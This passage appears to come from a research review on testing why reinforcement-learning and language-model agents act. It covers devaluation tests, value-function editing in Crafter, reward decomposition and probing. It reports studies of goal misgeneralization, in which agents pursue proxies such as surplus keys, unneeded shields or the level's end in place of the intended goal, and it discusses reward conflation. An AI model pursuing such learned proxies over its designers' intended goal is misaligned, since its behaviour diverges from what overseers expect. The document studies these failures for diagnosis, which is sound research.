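With a reliable beam and a rival that never leaves by itself, ΔP is 1 and the advantage of firing is 10.5 apples, as before. If the beam is broken, or if the rival always leaves anyway, ΔP is 0 and firing is half an apple worse than gathering. Firing breaks even at a ΔP of about 0.045. Even a rival that leaves unaided 90% of the time is worth shooting, because ΔP is then 0.1 and the advantage is 0.6 apples. Continued firing is therefore not evidence of anything until degradation is almost complete.

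Devaluing apples may not reveal whether an agent fires only to get them, because such an agent may keep firing afterward. If each apple is worth *v* instead of 1, the advantage becomes *v* × (11.0ΔP − 0.5), so lowering *v* doesn't change which action is better as long as *v* stays positive. If *v* is zero, firing and gathering are both worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to stop firing.

The agent needs another reward that it would lose by firing. One could add berries that the rival doesn't eat, and then make either the apples or the berries worthless. An agent that fires to get apples should stop when apples are worthless, because each shot takes time it could spend picking berries, and should keep firing when berries are worthless. This copies the design of the experiment with two groups of rats. Alternatively, one could make apples plentiful, so that the agent gives up a whole apple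 each time it fires.

A trained network with a fixed Q estimate that does not reflect these changes will keep firing in every version. A successor agent that learns the new rewards will stop firing when apples become plentiful, but it will keep firing if the beam breaks, because its stored totals still predict 25 steps alone.

### Proposals for language models

Schulz and Scheuber propose running a devaluation test on a language-model agent. They are studying whether compulsive behaviour in people comes from overgrown habits or weak goal-directed control, but the design would suit other claims about why an agent acts. Experimenters would train two identical copies of the agent, one briefly and one for longer, by rewarding particular responses to cues. They would then devalue an outcome, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or by telling the agent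 that the outcome is worthless. Finally, they would test the agent without giving it feedback.

If habit is responsible, only the copy with long training should keep responding. That copy should still predict correctly which response earns which outcome, and silencing the pathway from cue to response should stop it from responding. If weak goal-directed control is responsible, both copies should keep responding even when the pathway is silenced, and both should predict the outcomes poorly.

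Schulz and Scheuber report no results from this design. One difficulty is that a language model may imitate habits it has read about. Schulz and Scheuber would check this with a "told copy", which is given a written description of the training history but receives no training. If the told copy behaves the same way, the experiment can't distinguish a trained habit from a response to a description. The silencing test avoids that problem, but it works only if habit and goal-directed control can be separated inside the network. They can be in Moskovitz and colleagues' agent, but perhaps not in an ordinary language model. It is also unclear how much training would be enough to create a habit. Schulz and Scheuber cite de Wit and colleagues, who tried five times to create habits in healthy people through overtraining and failed each time.

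Their separate preprint comes closer to testing contingency. In each of sixteen pairs, two identical copies of a small language model performed the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. In every pair, that copy later learned a new task faster. The effect of training therefore seems to depend on whether a model's actions affect its rewards, and not just on how much reward it receives, but the experiment doesn't show why a model takes any particular action.

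### Surplus keys and unneeded shields

Langosco and colleagues ran something close to a devaluation test on an agent in a maze of keys and chests. The agent collects keys by touching them and earns reward only by opening chests, each of which uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

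The agent still took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although the delay reduced its discounted return. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe this behaviour but don't report how often it occurred. They conclude that the agent had learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

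That would mean the agent pursues keys for their own sake, but a habit of heading for anything that looks like a key would explain the behaviour equally well. The agent's attraction to the inventory pictures slightly favours the habit, because chasing them gets the agent no keys.

Another change to the environment can sometimes decide between two such descriptions. The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin might have been heading for the wall there, or just running right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there.

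In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an agent that collects shields in a 14-by-14 grid. The grid starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gets +1 for each apple and -1 when a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Picking up a shield never earns reward, and shields are useless once the monsters are gone.

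The researchers trained some agents on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, and others on episodes of 100 or 200 steps. They then tested all the agents for 200 steps. Agents from the 25-step episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, and finished with more shields and fewer apples than agents from the 200-step episodes. Agents from the 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those from the 200-step ones, and once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as a random agent. The comparison with a random agent makes this result easier to interpret than the one with the keys, because it shows how many shields an agent picks up just by wandering.

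*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how such preferences can survive training. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that pursuing the wrong goal lowers an agent's return in a fraction α of training levels but leads to perfect behaviour in the rest. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then has an average return at most α below the best possible. If training may stop at any policy within ε of the best, it can stop at this agent whenever α is no larger than ε.

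The theorem shows only that training can leave the wrong goal in place. In Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that training cannot leave the wrong goal in place if it concentrates on whichever levels leave the agent's return furthest below the best possible. For the key collector, those would be mazes with too many keys.

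### A useless key on a text map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, would pick up a useless key. The model saw a complete text map of a maze and had to walk to a goal square one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

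The door therefore made a difference of 83 percentage points, so most of the key collecting in the original maze depended on the key's use. The 75% also calls for caution, because only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal. Such moves lead away from the goal or into a wall, so many of them would approach a key on the opposite side of the maze from the goal.

A second maze had two equally short routes, one of which passed through a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key present and in 75.5% of runs on the same map without the key. With about a hundred runs of each kind, that gap could easily be due to chance.

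Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that the instructions do not always override this association. This is plausible, but the model might also have misread the map and taken the key as a precaution. Replacing the key with an object that has the same function but an unfamiliar name would help separate these explanations.

The researchers also examined the model's activations in mazes without keys. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to identify the contents of each square from the activations just before the model began to reason. The probe was right about 70% of the time, and up to 75.7% on 11-by-11 maps, where a simpler linear probe was right 39.1% of the time. Its top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, but it identified walls poorly.

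On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map would have been right on the map the probe recovered. A blurred map could therefore explain many of the model's mistakes, although some wrong moves will also be right on a blurred map by chance.

After the model had reasoned, accuracy in recovering the map fell from 75% to 60%, while a second probe's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 42% to 66%. Longer plans were much harder to recover. The best probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

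To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced its activations with ones from a map on which the agent or the goal had moved. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activations in every layer, and only at the map tokens or the token just before the answer. Replacing a single layer's activations at the positions where the probe had read the map had no effect. These results suggest that the model roughly represents where it is and where it is going, but they don't explain why it picks up useless keys, because the probe did not test for keys.

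### Means written into the reward

In the experiments with surplus keys and unneeded shields, the reward was correct and the agent learned something else. Marklund and colleagues analyse what happens when the reward function itself treats a means as an end. They call this conflation. If r is the true reward and V is the value of each state under the best policy, a mistaken reward r̂ conflates the two when, apart from a change of scale and a constant,

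r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

for some β greater than 0 and at most 1. The agent then receives some reward just for being in a promising position.

Their example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental state gives −1, and the terminal state gives a large reward M. An agent that tries to leave the common state has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental state on each step. From there it can stay or move to the terminal state, which sends it back to the common state.

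Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. The best policy always moves on and earns an average of 0.97 per step. Suppose the designers mistakenly assign the instrumental state a reward of 5, a twentieth of the reward for the real goal. Under the mistaken reward, staying earns 5 per step and moving on earns 1.03, so the agent stays forever. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Any mistaken reward above 0.99 causes this.

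The example works only if the agent can't return often to the state that matters and can stay as long as it likes in one that is only a step towards it. Marklund and colleagues prove that for large enough M and small enough ε, any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to this worst outcome. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a more general version to future work.

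Developers can easily conflate reward with value when they learn a reward function from human choices, as they often do for language models. People tend to prefer an option partly for what they expect it to lead to, but the standard method assumes that they judge only what they have seen. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and take future value into account, the method can learn the value function V, up to a constant, instead of the reward function r.

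In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on the video game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stopped at the top rung and stayed there because the learned reward function gave it credit for being close to the key. It was maximising the reward it had received in training, and more training with the same reward would not have changed that. Someone who knew only the game's score would wrongly think that the agent had come to value a means for its own sake.

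### Exposing a confounded explanation

Even when an agent does exactly what its designers want, the obvious explanation may be wrong. In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a 2020 DeepMind report, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained two agents in a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at one end of the crossbar. In agent A's training, the floor was always grass when the pill was on one side and sand when it was on the other. Agent B trained on every combination of floor and side. In mazes that kept agent A's pairing, both agents turned left with a probability of 0.996 when the pill was on the left, so both appeared to be going for the pill.

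The researchers then moved the pill without changing the floor. When the pill was on the left, agent B still turned left with a probability of 0.996, but agent A's probability of turning left fell to 0.536, close to chance. When they changed the floor instead, agent A followed the floor at least 98.7% of the time, while agent B ignored it. So agent A's turns depended on the floor, and the researchers could not have discovered this just by watching the agent in the original mazes.

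Another of their experiments concerns a key that is sometimes unnecessary. A reward lay behind a door that was open in some episodes and closed in others. Both agents took the key in 99.8% of runs with the door closed. With the door open, one agent took it in 51.3% of runs and the other, which had trained only with closed doors, in 99.6%. When the researchers prevented the second agent from taking the key, its success rate fell from 99.3% to 33.4%. Its key collecting was clearly useful overall, yet it did not depend on whether the key was needed. (Even the first agent took an unnecessary key half the time, possibly because the key often lay near its path.)

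Déletang and colleagues acknowledge that this method depends on someone thinking of the right alternative. The floor was easy to spot in a maze with only a few features, but in a realistic environment, researchers might not think to vary the confounding feature.

### What a failed test proves

An agent may keep taking an action after its effect has become worthless because it hasn't detected the change, so persistence alone doesn't show that the action is a habit. The agent that always took the key had never seen an open door in training, so its network may never have learned to tell an open door from a closed one. Similarly, a frozen network that gets no sign of a change will keep acting as before, whatever the reason for the action.

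Researchers can check this in rats by offering them the food after the test. If a rat refuses to eat but had kept pressing the lever, a continued liking for the food can't explain the pressing. The equivalent for an artificial agent is to give it another decision that depends on the same fact. For example, a gatherer could choose between two patches, one of which its rival is about to leave. If the gatherer goes to that patch and then shoots the rival anyway, it has used the information to choose a patch but not to decide whether to shoot. Asking a language model whether it noticed the change is a weaker check, because a correct answer doesn't show that the fact was available to the process that chose the action.

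An agent may also persist for other innocent reasons, such as a downside too small to matter or a second benefit that the experimenter overlooked, like safety from the rival's beam. A language-model agent may also continue a plan simply because its transcript already contains many steps towards it.

The shield experiment provides good evidence that the agents trained on short episodes weren't collecting the late shields for protection. They saw the whole grid at every step, collecting unnecessary shields left them with fewer apples, and agents trained on longer episodes learned to respond to the monsters' absence using the same kind of network. The experiment doesn't settle whether the agents had come to want shields or only had a habit of picking them up. One could test this by filling an agent's inventory to its limit of ten, so that touching another shield adds nothing. An agent that wants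 to have shields should then leave the rest alone, while one acting from habit should keep walking towards them.

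## What a learned value function reveals

Breaking the beam or making apples plentiful tests what an agent does. If the agent learned by an actor–critic method, an experimenter can also test its critic, the learned function that estimates the return from a given state. The experimenter changes one feature of a state, runs the critic again and measures how much the estimate changes. If the estimate rises when the rival is removed from the screen, the critic has learned to associate the rival's absence with a higher return, even though the game gives no reward for it.

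### Editing states in Crafter

Naderi and colleagues used this method on their Crafter agent. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common actor–critic algorithm, and used the network as it was after 10 billion steps of play. Its input was a list of symbols for the terrain and creatures in view, the inventory, and the agent's health, food, water and energy. The network had no memory of earlier steps. The researchers froze its weights and had the agent play 10,000 new episodes to collect states they could edit.

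For each state, Naderi and colleagues made several versions that differed only in the chosen features. They used the rules of the game to predict which versions should have higher values, and called this prediction the expected ordering. A state counted as a success only if the critic's estimates matched the expected ordering.

In Crafter, an agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond. The researchers took the state just before the first diamond was collected in each successful episode, when the agent was facing the diamond with the pickaxe in its inventory. They dropped 21 states in which the agent had the materials to make another pickaxe. They made four versions of each remaining state, with or without the pickaxe and with the diamond left in place or turned to stone. The version with both diamond and pickaxe should get the highest value estimate, and it did in 95.6% of cases, compared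 with the 25% expected from random estimates.

| Test | What should be largest | States | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Value with both a diamond and an iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron | Value with both iron and a stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Plant | Value with a ripe plant, compared with an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Water | Gain from visible water when water level and health are both low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
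| Food | Gain from a visible cow when food level and health are both low | 9,692 | 83.2% |

The water test used eight versions of each state, combining health of 2 or 9 out of 9, a water level of 0 or 9, and any water in view either kept or replaced with grass. The gain from water is the value estimate with water in view minus the estimate without it. Naderi and colleagues predicted that this gain would be positive, and larger for a thirsty agent in poor health than in the other three conditions. The food test used the same design, with cows in place of water.

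The critic also seems to have used the inventory as a shortcut for tracking what the agent had already achieved. Each achievement gives a reward only once, so the true value of a state falls as the agent earns more of them, but the network has no memory of earlier steps. When the researchers swapped inventories between a state 20% of the way through an episode and one 80% of the way through, the estimate was lower with the later inventory in both states in 89.1% of episodes.

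Because of this shortcut, a critic could pass the diamond test without having learned that the pickaxe makes the diamond collectable. If it added 0.5 for any visible diamond and 0.2 for any iron pickaxe, the version with both would score 0.7 and always rank first. This is unlikely because extra tools generally lowered the critic's estimates. If a pickaxe subtracted a fixed amount, the diamond without the pickaxe would rank first, and the critic would fail. A more direct test would compare how much a diamond raises the estimate with the pickaxe and without it. The water and food tests already compare gains in this way, so they are better evidence that the critic combines features, even though their success rates are lower.

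The same double edit would work for the two gatherers. Suppose the observation shows how long the rival will be gone. When apples are scarce, removing the rival for 25 steps should raise a correct estimate from 50 to 61.1. When apples are so plentiful that each agent always gets one a step, the estimate should stay at 100. A critic that attached a fixed bonus to the rival's absence would add about 11 in both cases.

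### Which of these steps earn nothing

Most of the Crafter tests concern steps that earn a reward. The agent gets a reward of 1 for collecting its first diamond, first iron or first ripe plant, and the edited states come just before it does so. Making a first iron pickaxe also earns a reward of 1, so an agent would have a direct reason to make one even in a world without diamonds. The diamond test is narrower and can isolate the value of still having the pickaxe after the agent has received that reward. Having the pickaxe earns nothing, so any value it has must come from what the agent can do with it.

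Water and food come closer to the reward-neutral case. An agent earns a reward of 1 for its first drink and 1 for the first cow it eats. Later drinks and meals earn no direct reward, but they keep the agent alive and prevent losses of health, which carry a penalty of 0.1 per point. The edited states lie five steps before a drink or a meal, so the moves towards the water are usually also reward-neutral.

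The researchers took the first suitable state in each episode, and in many of these the coming drink was probably the agent's first, so its reward of 1 was still available. The critic might even have used a low water level as a sign that the agent had not drunk yet. One part of the test largely avoids this problem by comparing poor health with full health while the water level is zero in both. The gain from visible water was larger in poor health in 85.6% of states, and the figure for cows was 83.5%. A bonus for the first drink should be the same at either health level, so this difference suggests that the critic valued water partly for survival. Repeating the test on second and later drinks would settle whether it did.

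The method failed on stone, the resource an agent collects repeatedly without reward. With stone in view, the critic usually gave a lower estimate when the agent had a wooden pickaxe than when it had none, although the agent can't collect stone without one. Naderi and colleagues think the inventory shortcut outweighed the small value of such a common resource. A low success rate can therefore mean that an effect is too small for this test to detect.

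### Walking into lava

Stepping into lava ends a Crafter episode at once and earns nothing, yet 69.0% of the 10,000 episodes ended that way. Naderi and colleagues trace this to the reward scheme. An agent that starves from full health loses 0.9 on the way, while death by lava carries no penalty. Because no reward can follow the end of an episode, the action value of stepping into lava is exactly 0, and its advantage is

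0 − V(s)

The advantage is positive whenever V(s) is below zero. An agent that has finished every achievement can only lose health and perhaps regain it later, when discounting makes the gain smaller than the loss. Its V(s) is therefore negative, and the lava benefits it only by preventing later penalties.

The critic's estimates fit this account fairly well. Just before the agent entered lava, the estimate was negative in 71.8% of cases. Food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2%, and health was still full in 57.2%. Lava ended 78.0% of the episodes in which the agent had collected a diamond, and so had less left to gain, against 64.2% of the others. The researchers also trained a second agent with a penalty of 2 for any death. It stopped walking into lava and got better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a plant. (They describe the negative states as "depressed"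 and the deaths as suicide, but the arithmetic needs neither word.)

Some of these deaths could instead be accidents that training never corrected. An agent with almost nothing left to gain loses almost nothing by dying, so training does little to make it careful near lava. Accidental deaths would also come late in an episode, from states with low estimates, and a penalty for dying would remove them too. The accident explanation doesn't predict estimates below zero rather than close to it, but 28% of them were not below zero. To judge the 71.8%, one would need to know how often the estimate was negative in similar late states where the agent stayed out of the lava. The same comparison is needed for the 99.2%, because an agent late in an episode may nearly always be short of something.

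The result of adding a death penalty is evidence about training more than about the finished network. It shows that the first agent learned to enter lava, or failed to learn to avoid it, because dying carried no penalty. The penalty of 2 applied to every death, not only deaths in lava, so the second agent also had a stronger reason to keep eating and drinking, and would have reached fewer of the states from which the first agent entered lava.

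Two other experiments would test the stated reason more directly. The first is to train an agent with free death but no penalty for losing health. No state could then have a negative value, so the agent would have no penalties to escape by entering lava. The second is to freeze the original network, take the states one step before the lava, fill up food, water and energy, and check whether the policy becomes less likely to step into the lava.

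### Attribution in CoinRun

Earlier work looked inside a critic instead of editing its input. In 2020, researchers studied a CoinRun agent whose single network produced both the policy and the value estimate. Only the coin gave a reward, so the estimate was the chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted. The researchers used attribution, which calculates how much each part of a hidden layer raises or lowers the output, and grouped the layer's activity into a few features. Several features matched objects in the game, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

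This helped explain some of the critic's errors. In one frame, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, resembled a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85%, mainly because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

The researchers then tested the buzzsaw feature by altering the weights to blind the network to it. The share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to other hazards barely changed. The policy therefore depended on the same feature that attribution had linked to value. It must also have had other ways to detect buzzsaws, because the unaltered agent lost 32.2% of levels to them when they were truly invisible.

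Neither attribution nor editing establishes which future outcomes the critic's value estimate reflects. For example, a buzzsaw lowers the estimate, presumably because the agent may hit it and miss the coin, but the researcher infers that reason from knowing the game.

### Two futures with the same value

Yau and colleagues prove that the missing step can't, in general, be recovered from the values. Their proof uses the task with two equally good branches, where two agents can learn identical Q values but take different branches because they break the tie differently. A method that has only the Q values must give the same answer for both agents, so it will be wrong about one of them. This also rules out training a second model to predict an agent's future from the records of earlier agents with similar values.

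A similar ambiguity arises even without a tie when the observer doesn't know what the agent has learned about its environment. Suppose the gatherers' game has two versions. In the first, the beam removes the rival for 25 steps. In the second, the rival stays, but the beam shakes a tree and brings down 11.1 extra apples, which the shooter collects on the next step. Firing is worth 60.5 and gathering is worth 50 in both versions, so an agent that has learned either game correctly assigns the same two values. Yet the whole advantage of firing comes from the rival's absence in the first game and from the extra apples in the second.

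An observer with a copy of the game could run the policy forward to see an action's consequences, but these may differ from the ones that shaped the agent's estimate. In a blackjack example from Yau and colleagues, an agent that learned from a small, fixed set of recorded hands stopped drawing cards too early because its estimates exaggerated the chance of going over 21. Simulated games with a fair supply of cards would not reveal that exaggeration.

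### Recording the future along with the value

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to record the expected future while the agent learns. They call the record a belief map. For each state and action it holds a table, H(s,a), which resembles the successor representation but counts later actions as well as later states. Each time the learning rule changes Q(s,a), a matching rule changes H(s,a):

H(s,a) ← H(s,a) + α[1(s,a) + γH(s′,a′) − H(s,a)]

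Here α is the learning rate, a′ is the action with the highest Q value in the next state, and 1(s,a) adds one visit to the current state and action. This is the Q-learning rule with a visit in place of the reward. If both tables start at zero, Q(s,a) exactly equals the sum of the expected visits, each multiplied by its reward, at every stage of training. The map therefore reflects what the agent has learned, including its mistakes.

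The guarantee holds only for agents that store their values in a table. Neural networks start from random weights, so the map and the values don't match at first, though they may come to match approximately. The ambiguity in the proof also occurred in practice in a small taxi game, where the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different routes of equal value.

Successor features reduce the size of the record. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced them to help agents reuse what they had learned when the reward changed. Instead of counting visits to every state, the method describes each step by a short list of features, φ, and writes the reward as a weighted sum of them, r = φ·w. The action value then splits into two parts:

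Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)·w

The successor features ψ(s,a) are the expected discounted totals of each feature after the agent takes action a in state s, and the weights w give the reward per unit of each feature. The totals obey a Bellman equation with the features in place of reward, so any method that learns values can also learn ψ for a finished policy. Successor features fitted this way describe what actually follows from the policy. If apples happened to be abundant after a few early shots and the agent overvalued its beam as a result, a belief map learned at the time would reflect that coincidence, but successor features fitted afterwards would not.

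### Splitting the value by type and by time

Many tasks add several kinds of reward together. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues keep a separate action value for each kind. The agent chooses the action with the highest total, and each value estimates how much of its kind of reward will follow if the agent keeps choosing that way. The difference between two actions is then a list of gains and losses. When the list is long, the researchers pick out the smallest set of gains that outweighs all the losses, which they call a minimal sufficient explanation.

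They tried the method on Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires engines to land a craft gently. The designers had added small rewards for slowing down and approaching the pad, to make learning easier. These small rewards accounted for almost all of the agent's preferences near the ground, where one would expect the penalty of 100 for crashing to matter most.

Another agent in the same game tended to crash, seemingly on purpose. It used an older algorithm that calculates each component of the value as if the agent will act only for that component's kind of reward. The decomposition showed that the agent left its engines off because it predicted that firing them would bring further penalties for fuel, speed and instability. This closely resembles the lava case, but here the researchers could see which penalties decided the choice. The predictions were inaccurate because the components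 don't reflect how the agent will actually act. They still explain the choice, since the agent acted on their sum. Crafter's rewards would be easy to split into achievements and changes in health. If the agent enters lava to avoid losing health, the health component of the value of staying alive should be negative and outweigh the reward still expected from achievements.

One can also split the value by time. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, replace the single Q value with a list containing the expected reward at each of the next N steps and one total for everything later. In their example, a drone can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, flying up is worth 3.26 and flying down 3.52. The two lists differ far more than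 the totals:

Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26

Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Each list adds up to the Q value.

Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to produce such lists, using the old agents as teachers. The new agents scored slightly higher than their teachers on all three games tested, for example 399 against 387 on Breakout. In the submarine game Seaquest, the researchers compared firing now with doing nothing. The forecast reward came sooner with firing, but the forecasts after that were the same, presumably because the agent would have fired a moment later anyway. A single Q value would show only a small advantage for firing, not that the shot earns a reward either way. However, the lists come from the retrained network, and the old one may have relied on different forecasts.

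*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) extends the split by time from rewards to any event the user can define. For a finished policy, the method learns the probability of the event at each future step, both for the action the agent chose and for alternatives. It can therefore forecast events that never earn a reward, such as a rival's absence.

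### What each method prints for the beam

The methods would give the following output for the original two-gatherer game with a shooter that fires once and then shares the patch again.

| Method | Firing | Gathering |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Q value | 60.5 | 50.0 |
| Reward by type | Apples: 60.5 | Apples: 50.0 |
| Reward by time | 0, then 0.99 falling to 0.78 at step 25, then 0.39 and falling | 0.50, 0.495, 0.49 and so on |
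| Belief map | 1 shot, 22.0 steps gathering alone, 77.0 steps sharing | 100 steps sharing |
| Successor features for apples and the rival's absence | 60.5 apples, 22.0 steps of absence | 50.0 apples, 0 steps of absence |
| Chance that the rival is absent, by time | 0 now, 1 for the next 25 steps, then 0 | 0 throughout |

(The counts of steps and apples are discounted totals.)

Splitting the value by type of reward adds nothing here, because apples are the only type. Even if the rival could fire back, the shooter's safety would be counted as more apples, since being hit would only make it miss apples. Safety would be listed separately only if the designers had added a penalty for being hit.

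Breaking the reward down by time step is more informative. Compared with gathering, firing loses 0.5 on the first step, gains about half an apple on each of the next 25, and makes no difference after that. In the version with the tree, the whole 11.0 gain would come on the second step. The timing distinguishes the two games, but someone still has to notice that the gain lasts exactly as long as the rival is absent.

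The belief map shows the connection directly. An hour of gathering alone earns twice as much reward as an hour of sharing. The calculation is 22.0 × 1 + 77.0 × 0.5 = 60.5, and most of the difference from gathering comes from the steps.

With successor features, the answer depends on which features the user chose. In the table, apples have a weight of 1 and the rival's absence has a weight of 0, because the game rewards only apples, so the absence looks like a by-product. If the features were instead steps spent gathering alone and steps spent gathering together, with weights of 1 and 0.5, the absence would account for the advantage. Both descriptions are correct. The formal definitions of intention also depend on the choice of variables in this way.

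None of these outputs is evidence that the agent used the forecast. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, point out that an agent may ignore a prediction trained alongside it. In their design, the network forecasts the future totals of human-named features, then calculates each action's value from those forecasts alone. The agent has no other basis for preferring one action to another, so a correct breakdown of the calculation explains its preference.

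Even this may leave open whether removal is a means or an end. Suppose such an agent forecasts apples, steps without the rival, and shots. It could set the action value equal to the forecast of apples, or it could use

50 + ½ × (steps without the rival) − ½ × (shots)

Both formulas give 60.5 for firing and 50 for gathering, so training in the original game can't distinguish them. If apples then became plentiful and the forecasts adjusted, an agent with the first formula would stop firing and one with the second would continue. Before running that test, a researcher using Lin and colleagues' design can look up which formula the agent has learned.

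### Unfamiliar states, correlates and the actor

A network returns a number for any input, including states unlike any in its training data. Swapping inventories between early and late states in Crafter can place an agent with almost no tools deep in a cave that it would normally need tools to reach. Some replacements also add new effects, and Naderi and colleagues note that the agent can mine the stone they put in place of a diamond. As a partial check, the experimenter can start real episodes in a simulator from both versions of a state and compare the difference in measured return with the difference in the critic's estimates. But if the game's rules make a state impossible to reach, a wrong estimate there reveals little about what the critic learned.

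A critic can also be accurate throughout training while responding to the wrong thing. In the standard CoinRun levels, where the coin always sits by the end wall, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that adding or removing the coin did not discernibly change it. The 2020 attribution work found a more extreme case in an agent trained on only 100 levels. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level and depended on irrelevant background objects, apparently because the network had memorised how long each level took. Someone who saw only the estimates from the training levels might have concluded that both critics had learned the task.

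Editing one feature at a time is a good way to expose such correlates if the experimenter thinks of the right feature. Naderi and colleagues found the inventory shortcut in Crafter because they noticed that the estimates fell during each episode and asked how a network without memory could track the episode's progress.

The most serious limitation is that the actor, not the critic, chooses the actions. In Langosco and colleagues' test with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The two had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though the actor learned from the critic's estimates.

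*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) explains why a critic can need more information than an actor, using the example of an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act perfectly, the actor only needs to distinguish parts it should accept from parts it should reject. The critic has to forecast the total reward, so it needs to know much more, such as how many parts are still to come.

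They then measured what information PPO agents had encoded after training on a set of video games. When the actor and critic had separate networks, the actor's representation contained 96% less information about which states follow one another than a shared representation did, while the critic's contained 324% more. Both contained more information about value than the shared one, but knowledge of the environment's dynamics was concentrated in the critic.

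So with the two gatherers, a critic could forecast the rival's 25-step absence and the extra apples while the actor fired only in response to a pattern on the screen. The critic's forecast would then help to explain why training reinforced the shots, but not why the trained actor fires. Similarly, a value that a probe reads from a language model's activations doesn't by itself explain why the model acts as it does.

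The gap is much smaller with Q-learning, because the agent uses its value estimates to choose actions, so breaking down those estimates helps explain the choice directly. For an actor–critic agent, an experimenter can also feed every edited state to the actor and record its action probabilities. If the Crafter critic gives water a higher value when the agent is thirsty, and the actor also becomes more likely to walk towards it, then the critic's forecast and the actor's behaviour at least depend on the same facts.

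## Whether a represented value or plan drives the action

An actor can select actions without using its critic's forecasts, and something similar can happen within a single network. One part may hold accurate information about where an action leads while the part that selects the action relies on something else. To explain an action by a value or plan inside the network, researchers therefore need to show both that the network represents it and that the action depends on it. They test the first with probes and the second by changing the network's activations.

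### Fitting a probe and checking it

The activations at one layer of a network form a list of numbers, *h*, often several thousand long. A linear probe predicts a quantity *y* from a weighted sum of them:

y ≈ w·h + b

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a gatherer's network forecasts its rival's absence. The researcher freezes the network, records *h* over many episodes and labels each record by whether the rival was absent ten steps later. The researcher then fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to best predict the labels from *h*, and tests the probe on new episodes. Researchers keep the probe simple because a powerful one could compute the answer itself from raw information in *h*.

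Even a simple probe can succeed for the wrong reason. When a gatherer is about to fire, its rival will soon be gone, so a probe that only detects the decision to fire will predict the rival's absence very well. To rule this out, the researcher could look only at steps where the agent fires and check whether the probe can tell working beams from broken ones.

Probes can also succeed through other shortcuts, which need different baselines. If a probe does equally well on the network's raw input, the network need not have computed anything. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes a further check by Hewitt and Liang, who trained control probes on consistent but meaningless labels and found that these often did well too. The important measure is therefore selectivity, the margin by which the real probe beats the control. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes for the colours of objects seemed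 to succeed in all six models tested, but there were only about eight colours, and the control probes did at least as well every time.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows how much such checks can remove. Google's Gemma-4-31B chose between two branches of a small graph described in text, and Sion probed for a state on the branch it did not choose, originally the last one. In all 300 pilot graphs, that state also had the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have identified it from the printed rewards alone.

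Sion switched to a state halfway along the branch and counted a success only if the probe was right on both graphs in a related pair. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of pairs, about what guessing would give. A baseline that used only seven features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5%. A later version also prevented a probe from identifying the state on the chosen branch and finding the other by elimination. In that version, the probe was right 52.1% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

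Sion doesn't conclude that the model ignores the branch it rejects. The original probe couldn't reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt, so its failure may be due more to the probe than to the model.

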